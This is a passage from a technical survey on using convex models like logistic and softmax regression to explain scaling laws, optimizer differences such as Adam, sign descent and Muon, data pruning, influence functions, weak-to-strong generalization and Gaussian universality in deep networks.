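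The term with m comes from classes the model can't represent, and the term with t from classes it hasn't had time to learn. The model has mK weights, so training takes compute C proportional to mKt. The best model is just large enough to represent the classes it will have time to learn. The loss then falls as (K/C)^((α−1)/(α+1)), up to a power of ln K.

For α = 2 this exponent is 1/3. Someone with 1,000 times as much compute should use 10 times as many components, train for 100 times as long, and expect a tenth of the loss.

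This result depends on how one shrinks the model. Theories of scaling in linear regression usually project the inputs onto random directions. Here, a random projection would keep the class means about equally far apart and hardly limit the classifier. Making a network wider is unlikely to add classes neatly in order of frequency, so the dependence on m is less likely to carry over than the dependence on t.

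### Predicted and measured exponents

Simon and colleagues list the prediction of scaling laws among the open problems of deep learning theory. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that the loss of the Pythia language models falls with training time t like t^(−1/3). The formula 1 − 1/α gives that exponent if α = 1.5, but α is close to 1 for words. The "classes" could instead stand for facts or skills, whose frequencies might fall off faster. But unless someone measures α for facts or skills independently, we can choose α to fit any exponent below 1.

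Liu and colleagues explain the exponent with a different softmax regression, in which the data need not follow a power law. A teacher with very large scores labels Gaussian inputs, so it puts nearly all its probability on one class for each input. The student's weights soon point in about the right direction and then mostly grow. The student splits its probability between classes only when its two highest scores are close together. The share of inputs where this happens is proportional to 1/β, where β is the typical size of the student's scores, so the loss falls like 1/β. The slope of the loss with respect to β is then of order 1/β², which makes β grow like t^(1/3) and the loss fall like t^(−1/3). This lasts until β gets close to the size of the teacher's scores.

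The same convex model can therefore produce a power law in two ways, and we can't tell from a matching exponent which one operates in a network. Liu and colleagues checked that Pythia's predictions are peaked enough for their argument to apply. A stronger test would be to train networks on data with much flatter distributions, where their regression predicts a nearly exponential fall in the loss.

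A third explanation relies on context. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the loss falls with the amount of training text, using only how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no fitted parameters, and it closely matched the exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two datasets. Neither quantity exists in a model where each class has a single typical input. If this explanation is right, the exponent depends on the text, and class frequencies alone can't predict it. The power laws of logistic regression and language models look similar, but they have not yet been shown to have the same cause.

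### Why gradient descent neglects rare words

There is better evidence on why gradient descent trains language models slowly. Its steps are proportional to the gradient, and rare classes contribute little to it. A larger step size would help the rare classes but make training unstable on the common ones. Adam avoids this problem by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

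For the noiseless model above, Kunstner and colleagues prove that under gradient descent with tiny steps, the loss on class i falls as 1/(πᵢt). Under sign descent, it falls exponentially, at the same rate for every class. The gradient descent result resembles the earlier one on importance weights, where a tenfold weight made training on an example ten times faster without changing the final classifier.

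Kunstner et al. (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each with about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. The researchers then created the same kind of imbalance in images by adding about 10,000 classes of five images each to MNIST, which has ten digits with about 5,000 images each. They made the new classes by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent had driven the loss of a convolutional network to zero on ordinary MNIST. On the new data, it made almost no progress on the half of the images that belonged to rare classes, while Adam learned both halves.

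On ImageNet, a residual network and a vision transformer trained about equally well with Adam and stochastic gradient descent when the classes were equally frequent, but better with Adam when the frequencies followed Zipf's law. A linear softmax regression with random inputs reproduced this gap. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped stochastic gradient descent. Changing the supposed cause, class imbalance, had the predicted effect in networks, so they share this mechanism with the linear model.

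Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, simplified a network to a convex model one step at a time. They began with a one-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, where sign descent beat gradient descent by a wide margin. The gap remained when they froze everything except the last layer, which makes the network an exact case of softmax regression. It also remained when they removed the attention layer, and when they gave every word the same input vector, so that the model could learn only how often each word occurs. *Softsign* (2026) varied the word frequencies in this last model. Sign updates helped little when the frequencies were nearly equal, and more as they became more uneven.

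Imbalance alone doesn't cause the problem. If all inputs are nearly perpendicular, even those within a class, gradient descent learns each example separately and fits rare classes as fast as common ones. Batch size also matters. Yadav and colleagues cite evidence that carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent can perform about as well as Adam with small batches. They also note that their proofs concern sign descent and that nobody has yet proved the corresponding advantage for Adam. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that class imbalance is the only reason for Adam's success.

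### Word pairs under Zipf's law

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies how the number of training steps grows with vocabulary size. The model predicts each word from the previous one. It is a linear regression because it uses the square loss, chosen because the path of training under the cross-entropy loss has no closed-form solution. The curvature of the loss in each direction is the frequency of a word.

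To reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value when α = 1 and the vocabulary has K words, gradient descent needs a number of steps of order K^(1−ε), and sign descent needs about √K. With 32,000 words and ε = 0.1, the model's equations give about 3,800 steps for gradient descent and 200 for sign descent. On real web text with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens, both optimizers scaled about as predicted.

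For α above 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs doesn't depend on the vocabulary size K, while sign descent still needs about √K steps. So sign descent's advantage on text doesn't hold in general. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) also finds that the advantage is conditional. In its model, sign updates can make better use of additional compute when noise dominates the error.

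Kunstner and Bach's results for gradient descent agree with those of Tsiolis and colleagues, who use a different loss. For α above 1 the error falls like t^(−(1−1/α)), and at α = 1 it falls linearly in ln t. The exponent comes from the class frequencies and is the same for both losses.

### Muon

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, called a singular value. Muon's step is the gradient matrix with all its nonzero singular values set to 1 (approximately, in practice). In two-class logistic regression the weights form a vector, which has only one singular value, so Muon reduces to gradient descent with steps of fixed length. With many classes the weights form a matrix, and Muon can differ from both gradient descent and sign descent.

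The usual convex model for studying this is a linear associative memory, which stores pairs such as a country and its capital. Item i has fixed input and output vectors, vᵢ and uᵢ. Given vᵢ, the model computes the score uⱼ·Wvᵢ for each answer j, then applies a softmax. Training changes only the matrix W, so the loss is convex.

Sign descent makes the update the same size in every entry of W, while Muon makes it the same size in every direction. Suppose two items have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and consider only the part of the update that raises the scores of correct answers. If the items' vectors lie along the coordinate axes, this part is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Both methods turn it into the identity matrix, which strengthens the two items equally. If the vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Every entry is now positive,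 so sign descent replaces the matrix with a matrix of ones, which strengthens only the common item. Muon still produces the identity, so it strengthens both items equally.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, prove a general version of this for perpendicular vectors. Sign descent can match Muon if it works in coordinates aligned with the items, but nobody knows those coordinates in a real network. When some labels are wrong and α is above 1, Muon's excess loss after T steps falls about as fast as 1/T², provided the step size is tuned to T. Gradient descent's excess loss falls no faster than T^(−(1−1/α)). At α = 2, training four times as long would divide the excess loss by 16 with Muon and by 2, at best, with gradient descent. On LLaMA-style models with about 100 million weights, the loss fell more steeply with Muon than with stochastic gradient descent.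 This result agrees with the direction of the prediction but doesn't test Muon's advantage over Adam.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared Muon with Adam by training a language model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps, using Muon for only some of its matrices. The standard version of Muon uses Adam for the embeddings and the last layer.

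| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Attention: query and key | 3.89 |
| Attention: value and output | 3.76 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All attention and feed-forward | 3.57 |

Earlier research had found that the value, output and feed-forward matrices store facts, much like the matrix W. Using Muon for these matrices gave about 94% of the total improvement. Using it for the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, helped little. In a separate test on invented biographies, where some people appeared far more often than others, both optimizers did well on the people who appeared often, and Muon did better than the other optimizer on those who appeared rarely.

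Muon's advantage over sign descent thus appears even in a convex model, without depth or features that change during training, provided the weight matrix's useful directions don't line up with its coordinates. In practice, engineers use Muon for the hidden layers, and the convex model represents one such layer with the rest of the network frozen. The model can't explain how those useful directions arise.

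The perpendicular vectors are also a strong restriction, because they allow no more items than features. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses random vectors instead, so a matrix for vectors with p features can store up to about p² items. With a large enough batch, a single step of Muon stores about p^(1+1/(2α)) items, and a single step of gradient descent stores about p^(1/(2α)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, with p = 1,000 and α = 1.5, Muon stores 10,000 items and gradient descent stores 10.

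With small batches, gradient descent and Muon store equally many items, because neither can learn an item that isn't in the batch. In the same example, gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at a batch size of about 32, and Muon at about a million. A simplified analysis of later steps suggests that once gradient descent has stored about p items, it improves at the same rate as Muon. The model therefore predicts that Muon helps most early in training and with large batches, and engineers have observed both in language models.

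## Testing training methods: data pruning, influence functions and weak supervision

Researchers have used convex models to evaluate three methods that concern the training data, as they did to compare Muon with gradient descent. Data pruning discards part of the data, influence functions estimate how much a prediction depends on one training example, and weak-to-strong training fits a model to labels from a weaker one.

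### Which examples to keep

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes pruning in a teacher–student set-up where the teacher labels n Gaussian inputs without mistakes. A briefly trained probe classifier scores each example by how strongly it favours the correct label, and examples with high scores count as easy. A new max-margin classifier then trains on the hardest or easiest fraction f of the examples. The replica method predicts its test error from κ, f and the angle between the probe's weights and the teacher's. If the probe ranks the examples perfectly, it is best to keep hard examples when data are plentiful and easy ones when data are scarce.

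With the square loss, one can check this by hand. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derives the test error for a perfect ranking. Let T be the distance of a kept example from the teacher's boundary. If more than p examples remain, the error is

(1/π) arctan √( κ/(f − κ) × E[T²] Var(T) / E[T]² )

The variance of T matters because the square loss wants every score to be exactly 1 or −1. If all the kept examples were equally far from the boundary, some multiple of the teacher's weights would achieve this and the error would be zero. For p = 1,000 features and n = 100,000 examples, the formula gives:

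| Training examples | Test error |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 2.4% |
| 2,000 at random | 21% |
| The 2,000 easiest | 9.7% |
| The 2,000 hardest | 0.27% |
| 2,000 in thin bands close to the boundary, but not on it | 0.23% |

Training on the hardest 2% of examples beats training on all of them. Dohmatob shows that for small κ the bands in the last row are optimal and should contain about 2p examples. The error is then about 0.23κ, whereas without pruning it shrinks only like √κ. But much of this gain makes up for a weakness of the square loss, since the error of a max-margin classifier trained on clean labels shrinks in proportion to κ even without pruning.

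When data are scarce, the fitted weights are close to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every example adds about the same amount of noise to this sum, but easy examples add more signal. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, training on all the data gives an error of 42.0%, compared with 41.1% for the easiest 54% and 47.3% for the hardest 54%. Dohmatob proves that 54% is the best share to keep for large κ, if the examples are ranked perfectly by difficulty. The benefit is small, and with a poor ranking, keeping all the data is better.

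Sorscher and colleagues also predict that pruning can beat power-law scaling. In their model, the error without pruning falls in proportion to 1/n, because most new examples lie far from the boundary and their labels are easy to guess. If the fraction kept, f, shrinks as the initial dataset grows, the error falls at least exponentially in the number of examples kept. This number excludes the discarded examples, which also had to be collected and ranked. The prediction also assumes a perfect ranking, which requires knowing the teacher's boundary before training has found it. If the probe is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. The error then returns to a power law.

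### Pruning images

Real images have no known teacher, so Sorscher and colleagues used other measures of difficulty, such as the average error of several networks early in training. A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 did better with hard examples when the initial dataset was large and with easy ones when it was small, as the linear classifier did. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger datasets more aggressively.

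They also varied the quality of the ranking by changing how long the probe network trained on SVHN. The error stayed above a power law when the probe had trained for only 4 epochs, as the theory predicts for a poor probe, but not when it had trained for 40. Together with the switch between easy and hard examples, this is good evidence for a shared mechanism. The evidence for exponential scaling is weaker because the curves cover a limited range of dataset sizes.

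Most measures of difficulty that worked on small datasets did poorly on ImageNet, where even the best could discard only about 20% of the images without hurting performance. One of the best needs no labels. It clusters the images by their features in a pretrained network and counts an image as hard if it is far from the centre of its cluster. Pruning with any of the measures made the class sizes more unequal, so Sorscher and colleagues had to partly rebalance them. Pruning worked much better for fine-tuning. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

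### When the labels are wrong

When data is plentiful and examples are accurately ranked by difficulty, it is best to keep the hard ones, which lie near the boundary, if the labels are good and the easy ones if they are not. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) models unreliable labels as coming from a teacher whose boundary differs from the true one. If the angle between the two boundaries is 18 degrees, 10% of the labels are wrong, all of them in the wedges between the boundaries. An example on the true boundary is mislabeled half the time, but one that is a standard deviation away is mislabeled only 0.1% of the time.

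In an ImageNet experiment, a model trained on part of the data labelled the images and ranked them by difficulty. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute this switch to better labels. But the earlier theory predicts the same switch from the amount of data alone. Label quality and the amount of data changed together, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

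Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to language models that learn mathematical reasoning. In published results for the AIME, a mathematics competition, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen problems, compared with 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, however, 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and a million gave 64.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues explain that the base model labels typical questions well and the hardest ones poorly. The fit is loose because, by their own account, a different and larger model wrote the solutions in such datasets, and the datasets differed in their sources as well as their size. Without a measurement of label quality, the results resemble what the theory predicts but do not confirm it.

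Text also contains difficult examples that teach little. According to *PPL-Factory* (2026), which ranks training examples by a language model's loss on them, keeping the easy ones can work best when 60–90% of the data is kept, because this removes noisy and atypical text. When much less is kept, a random selection from the middle of the ranking can be better. The middle has no such advantage in the noiseless perceptron, because the hardest examples there are always correctly labelled.

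### Removing one example

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example had been missing from its training set. Retraining without that example measures the change directly, but this takes a separate run for every example. Statisticians developed the method of influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017.

Let ŵ be the weights that minimize the total loss, so that the gradient there is zero, and let H be the Hessian. Let gᵢ and Hᵢ be example i's contributions to the gradient and the Hessian. Without this example, the gradient at ŵ is −gᵢ and the Hessian is H − Hᵢ. Newton's method jumps to the minimum of the quadratic approximation, so one step gives

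new weights ≈ ŵ + (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹ gᵢ

The influence function simplifies this further by leaving the Hessian unchanged:

new weights ≈ ŵ + H⁻¹ gᵢ

A single matrix inversion then serves for all n examples. In logistic regression, the two estimates differ only by a factor. Since Hᵢ = Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ and gᵢ is a multiple of xᵢ, a standard formula for matrix inverses shows that the Newton step is the influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where

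hᵢ = Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

This number, the example's leverage, measures how much of the curvature in its own direction the example supplies.

Without a penalty, the leverages of all n examples add up to p, so their average is κ. At κ = 0.01 the correction is about 1% for a typical example, but at κ = 0.2 the influence function gives 80% of the Newton step. Suppose there are four examples with x = 1, three labelled +1 and one labelled −1. The best weight is ln 3 = 1.10. Removing one positive example lowers it to ln 2 = 0.69, a drop of 0.41. The influence function predicts a drop of 0.33, and the Newton step predicts 0.44.

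*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes using the corrected estimate for each example and summing the estimates when several examples are removed. This takes only slightly more computation than the original method. The sum is less accurate when the removed examples are alike. In the case above, removing two positive examples lowers the weight by 1.10, but the rescaled estimates add up to only 0.89. With many features, different inputs tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the effects of removing them are closer to additive. For linear regression on Gaussian data, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that the sum stays close to a full Newton step as long as the number of removed examples is much smaller than n/√p.

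The experiments used logistic regression on photographs, sound recordings and emails, with fixed features mostly from pretrained networks. Each experiment removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the resulting change, while the rescaled version was close to the actual change in almost every case. On film reviews, the two versions agreed when n was much larger than p, but the ordinary version became less accurate as n decreased. They also agreed under a strong ridge penalty, because the curvature it adds remains when examples are removed.

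Researchers noticed in 2019 that influence estimates are often too small but still put groups of examples in roughly the right order. The correction explains why the order is preserved. If all examples have similar leverage, every estimate is too small by the same factor. In the cat and dog photographs, the ordinary estimates also got the order wrong, and rescaling corrected it.

Rubinstein and Hopkins expect high-dimensional logistic regression to be a good "model organism" for machine learning, but their experiments don't include a network whose features change during training. In their experiments on features from frozen networks, the trained model is itself a logistic regression.

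### A different question in deep networks

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for a network with several layers. Basu and colleagues had found such mismatches in 2020 and called influence estimates in networks "fragile" and "erroneous".

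Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three causes. First, a network's loss has many minima, so retraining from new random weights can end at a different one even if the removed example hardly matters. Second, the Hessian of a network may have no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to its diagonal, which in effect penalizes any move away from the current weights. Third, engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from longer training. None of these problems arises in ridge-penalized logistic regression trained to its minimum. The rescaling factor corrects for a different error, so it is unlikely to help much with them.

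They respond to the charge of fragility by arguing that influence functions estimate a different quantity, the result of pushing the trained network to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. Influence functions predict this result well. For most of the networks they studied, the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps above.

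This makes the method reasonable for some uses, such as looking for mislabelled examples, but less helpful for working out whether a model would have behaved differently if it had never seen a certain book. In practice, the calculation also treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights, an approximation that *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses for language models. Under this approximation, the network acts as a generalized linear model near its current weights. Its correspondence with logistic regression therefore reflects a shared mechanism for small changes, but fails for retraining from scratch.

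### Tracing what a language model learned

Checking influence estimates on a language model requires knowing which text the model learned something from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction. One test was on words such as "anymore", which need a negation. Removing the sentences with that construction cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, so it had learned the rule from them.

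For each test sentence that only the full model got right, they then looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence. For test sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of these contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. Many of the others were still relevant, such as those with "his" in place of "himself". Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France.

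In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. TRAK, a popular attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when a single document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test questions reduced the share it found to almost nothing.

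Part of the problem appears even in logistic regression, where each example's gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong label and so nearly vanishes for confident correct predictions. In the invented documents, the words that state a fact are often the ones the fine-tuned model has learned best, so they add little to a document's score. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss −ln P with −ln(P/(1 − P)), whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − P. In two-class logistic regression, the new gradient is −yx. They also scored each document by only its most influential words instead of averaging over all of them. Together, the two changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

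This departs from the influence formula, in which an example that the model already predicts confidently should count for little. But on a separate set of real facts, the new loss also improved predictions of the effect of retraining without the selected documents, possibly because the model wasn't yet confident when it learned the fact and the final gradient no longer reflects this. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting a language model's training data.

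### Learning from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues (2023) asked how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a test, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered most of the performance it would have reached with human labels. It did less well on chess puzzles and on reward modelling (predicting which answers people prefer). It sometimes learned to imitate GPT-2's mistakes.

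A simple regression shows how a student can beat its teacher. In an example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher sees the true label y mixed with noise:

√0.6 × y + √0.4 × noise

If y and the noise both have variance 1, the teacher's best prediction is 0.6y plus an error, and its mean squared error is 0.4. The student's features contain y but not the teacher's noise, so the student learns to predict about 0.6y, and its mean squared error is only 0.4² = 0.16. This happens even though the student has enough other features to fit the teacher's outputs on the training set almost perfectly.

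The student's task is easy here because its features don't contain the noise that caused the teacher's errors. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a harder case, in which the student could copy the teacher exactly. The teacher trains on n correct labels and then labels m new examples for the student. Both are linear classifiers that fit their labels with the shortest possible weight vector. The student has p features, s of which have high variance, and one of those s determines the true label. Let R be the total variance of the student's features divided by the variance of the feature that determines the label, and let R_T be the same ratio for the teacher.

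In the regime they study, the student would need more than about max(s, R²/p) correct labels to succeed. With the teacher's labels, it needs

m > (R_T/n) × max(s, R²/p)

so each correct label costs R_T/n weak ones. Suppose the teacher has 10 million features, R_T = 1 million and n = 10,000 correct labels. By the same formula it would need about 100,000, so it does little better than guessing. Let the student have p = 100 million, s = 100 and R = 316,000. It would need only about 1,000 correct labels, and therefore about 100,000 weak ones. The theorem concerns the limit of large n and ignores constants, so these numbers only illustrate the proportions.

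The student succeeds because it has many weak labels, and they agree with the truth slightly more often than not. The teacher's mistakes come mostly from many features that have low variance for the student. The shortest solution puts little weight on each of these features, so the mistakes do little harm to predictions on new inputs, as in benign overfitting. This requires the student to have better features than the teacher. If they have the same features, the conditions of the theorem contradict each other, so a model can't improve itself in this way.

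More weak labels don't always help. Random mistakes average out as labels are added, but the teacher's mistakes follow a rule that the student can represent. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher once it has far more examples than features, or with fewer examples if the features that mislead the teacher have moderately high variance for the student.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) extends the theory to a student that learns its own features. When weakly labelled data are scarce, the student's overfitting is benign if n|ν|⁴/(σ⁴p) is large and harmful if it is small. Here n is the number of examples, p is the number of features, ν is a signal that only some examples carry, and σ is the size of the noise. The formula omits a factor for how common the examples with the signal are. The same combination of n, p and signal strength determines whether a max-margin classifier can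 fit noisy labels safely.

So far, the evidence shows only a resemblance between the theory and language models. In both, some students surpass their teachers and others imitate them. But Wu and Sahai's theorem predicts a jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, whereas GPT-4 usually recovered only part of the gap. Wu and Sahai attribute such partial gains to finite data and to true labels that depend on several features at once. Their analysis applies most directly to linear classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal activations, or to fine-tuning that barely changes the features. A stronger test would keep both models fixed and vary only the number of weak labels. If the mechanism is shared, the student's accuracy should first rise above its teacher's and then, with enough labels, drop back towards it.

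## How far the results depend on Gaussian data

Some results about logistic regression hold for almost any inputs. Cover's count requires only a continuous distribution, and the theorems about max-margin classifiers and large step sizes apply to individual datasets. But the pruning formula in the last section, the inflation factor, the calibration error and most of the double descent calculations assume Gaussian inputs, and pixels, word counts and genetic variants are not Gaussian.

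Many non-Gaussian inputs lead to the same errors as Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. This is called Gaussian universality. For example, when Sur and Candès simulated genetic variants, the inflation factor matched the prediction.

### Sums of many features

A score is a sum with one term for each feature. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term, as long as a few terms don't dominate the sum. For example, if 1,000 features are each 1 or −1 at random, the score is nearly Gaussian when all the weights are equally large, but takes only two values when only one weight is nonzero.

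This makes universality plausible but doesn't prove it, because the fitted weights depend on the training inputs. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the scores of the training examples are usually not Gaussian even when the inputs are, since fitting pushes each score towards a value with a low loss. A proof has to compare whole fits. One way is to replace the training inputs with Gaussian ones, one example at a time, and show that the swaps together hardly change the result. Saeed and Montanari instead gradually change all the inputs into Gaussian ones at the same time.

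Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, used the swapping method for a two-layer network with a frozen, random first layer. The network's inputs are Gaussian, but its features are not, because each one is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs. Hu and Lu proved that the training and test errors have the same limits as if each feature were

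a × (weighted sum of the inputs) + b × (independent Gaussian noise)

where a and b depend only on the nonlinear function. For tanh, a is about 0.61 and b about 0.17. The frozen layer therefore gives the classifier only a noisy linear view of the inputs.

The theorem requires the numbers of inputs, features and examples to grow in proportion. The first layer's weights must be Gaussian and independent of the data, and the label may depend on only one weighted sum of the inputs. The loss must be smooth and convex, like the logistic loss, and the penalty must curve upwards in every direction, like ridge. The nonlinear function must be smooth and odd, which includes tanh but not ReLU, though a simulation with ReLU and the square loss also matched the Gaussian prediction. The result for the test error needs a further regularity condition on the Gaussian model. Even with only 200 inputs and 600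 examples, simulations of logistic regression on tanh features closely matched the Gaussian prediction.

Saeed and Montanari's theorem also covers non-convex losses and many other kinds of features. Its main condition concerns the "domain of Gaussianity", a set of weight vectors that give new inputs an approximately Gaussian score. If the teacher's weights and all weights allowed in training lie in this set, the lowest achievable training loss has the same limit as for Gaussian inputs. The features must also have thin tails. When they are independent, the weight vectors need only have bounded length and a largest weight that shrinks to zero as p grows. Extending the result to test error requires additional conditions. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, for example, the training loss and test error of the Gaussian model must both converge.

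Violating the main condition can change the result completely. Suppose each feature is 1 or −1 at random, and the loss is zero whenever the score is 1 or −1. A weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest then fits every example perfectly. With Gaussian inputs and enough examples per feature, no weight vector of the same length comes close to a perfect fit.

### Performance, scores and weights

Researchers use "universality" for several different claims. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, distinguish three:

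- Performance universality means that the errors are the same as for Gaussian inputs with equal mean and covariance.
- Score universality means that the score of a new input is Gaussian.
- Minimizer universality means that the fitted weights are Gaussian, in the sense that they vary like a Gaussian vector from one training set to another.

They argue that the third usually holds for smooth losses and penalties, even when the other two fail. Imagine fitting the model to many separate training sets. Let w̄ be the average of the fitted weight vectors, and let z be a standard Gaussian variable, independent of the new input x. The score of x then behaves like

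w̄·x + τz

where τ measures how much the score varies between training sets. This variation combines small errors in many weights, so it is Gaussian. The informative part w̄·x has whatever distribution the data have in the direction of w̄, and the score is Gaussian exactly when this part is. Sur and Candès's description of the fitted weights as a multiple of the true weights plus noise leads to a score of the same form.

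Yaakoubi and colleagues derive this formula from their conjectured extension of the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data, and they also assume minimizer universality. Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026) have since proved the formula by another method in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*. Their proof covers a class of losses that includes the logistic loss but not the square loss. It allows dependent features but requires independent examples and excludes heavy-tailed data. It also covers the lasso, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. With the lasso, individual weights need not be Gaussian, even though the variation in the score is.

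For classification, the formula gives a test error equal to the average over new examples of

Φ(−y w̄·x/τ)

To calculate it, we need to know how w̄·x is distributed in each class. The mean and covariance of the inputs are not always enough.

### Why the logistic loss is exposed

Yaakoubi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression problem that has n = 50 examples, p = 30 features and a ridge penalty. Each feature has a distribution with two peaks. With the square loss, the test error matches the Gaussian prediction although the scores are visibly non-Gaussian. When they mix in some of the absolute loss, |score − y|, the test error no longer matches the prediction.

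Results for the square loss do not depend on the data being Gaussian, because the gradient is linear in the score. The equations for the best weights contain only averages of products such as xᵢxⱼ and yxᵢ, and the expected squared error on new inputs also depends only on such averages. In logistic regression, each example's contribution to the gradient includes the predicted probability of the wrong label, 1/(1 + exp(y w·x)), and the average of this probability depends on the whole distribution of the scores.

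An example with a single feature and unlimited data shows this. Suppose yx is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 4. The best weight is 0.2 for the square loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss. Now suppose the feature is zero for 80% of the examples and yx = 5 for the rest. The mean and variance are unchanged, so the best weight for the square loss is still 0.2. But yx is never negative, so the logistic loss keeps falling as the weight grows, and no finite weight minimizes it.

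Even with the square loss, the error rate depends on whether the data are Gaussian. With any positive weight, the classifier is wrong on 31% of inputs in the Gaussian case. In the non-Gaussian case, it has to guess on 80% of inputs, so it is wrong on 40%.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, find the same pattern for random features when n and p grow in proportion to the square of the number of inputs. If the label depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, the Gaussian prediction fails if either the training loss or the measure of test error isn't quadratic. With this many features and examples, the model can learn the square of that weighted sum, and the square of a Gaussian variable is far from Gaussian. Hu and Lu's network has too few features and examples to learn it. Keeping a few non-Gaussian features explicitly and treating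 the rest as Gaussian gives the correct limits.

### Clusters and factors

Classification data often form clusters. Suppose the inputs form two equally large Gaussian clusters whose centres lie 3 units on either side of the teacher's boundary, with variance 1 in every direction within each cluster. A student whose weights point 45 degrees away from the teacher's mislabels 1.7% of new inputs. If the inputs came from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, the same student would mislabel 9.7%, because many more inputs would lie near the boundary. Yaakoubi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Pesce and colleagues as showing that Gaussian mixtures can break performance universality.

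They also show that their equations reproduce a 2025 result by Mai and Liao on linear factor mixtures. In that model, each input is a sum of many independent factors, a few of which carry information about the label. In the score, the uninformative factors add up to Gaussian noise, but the informative ones keep their own distributions. The error therefore depends on the distributions of the few informative factors, but not on how non-Gaussian the rest are.

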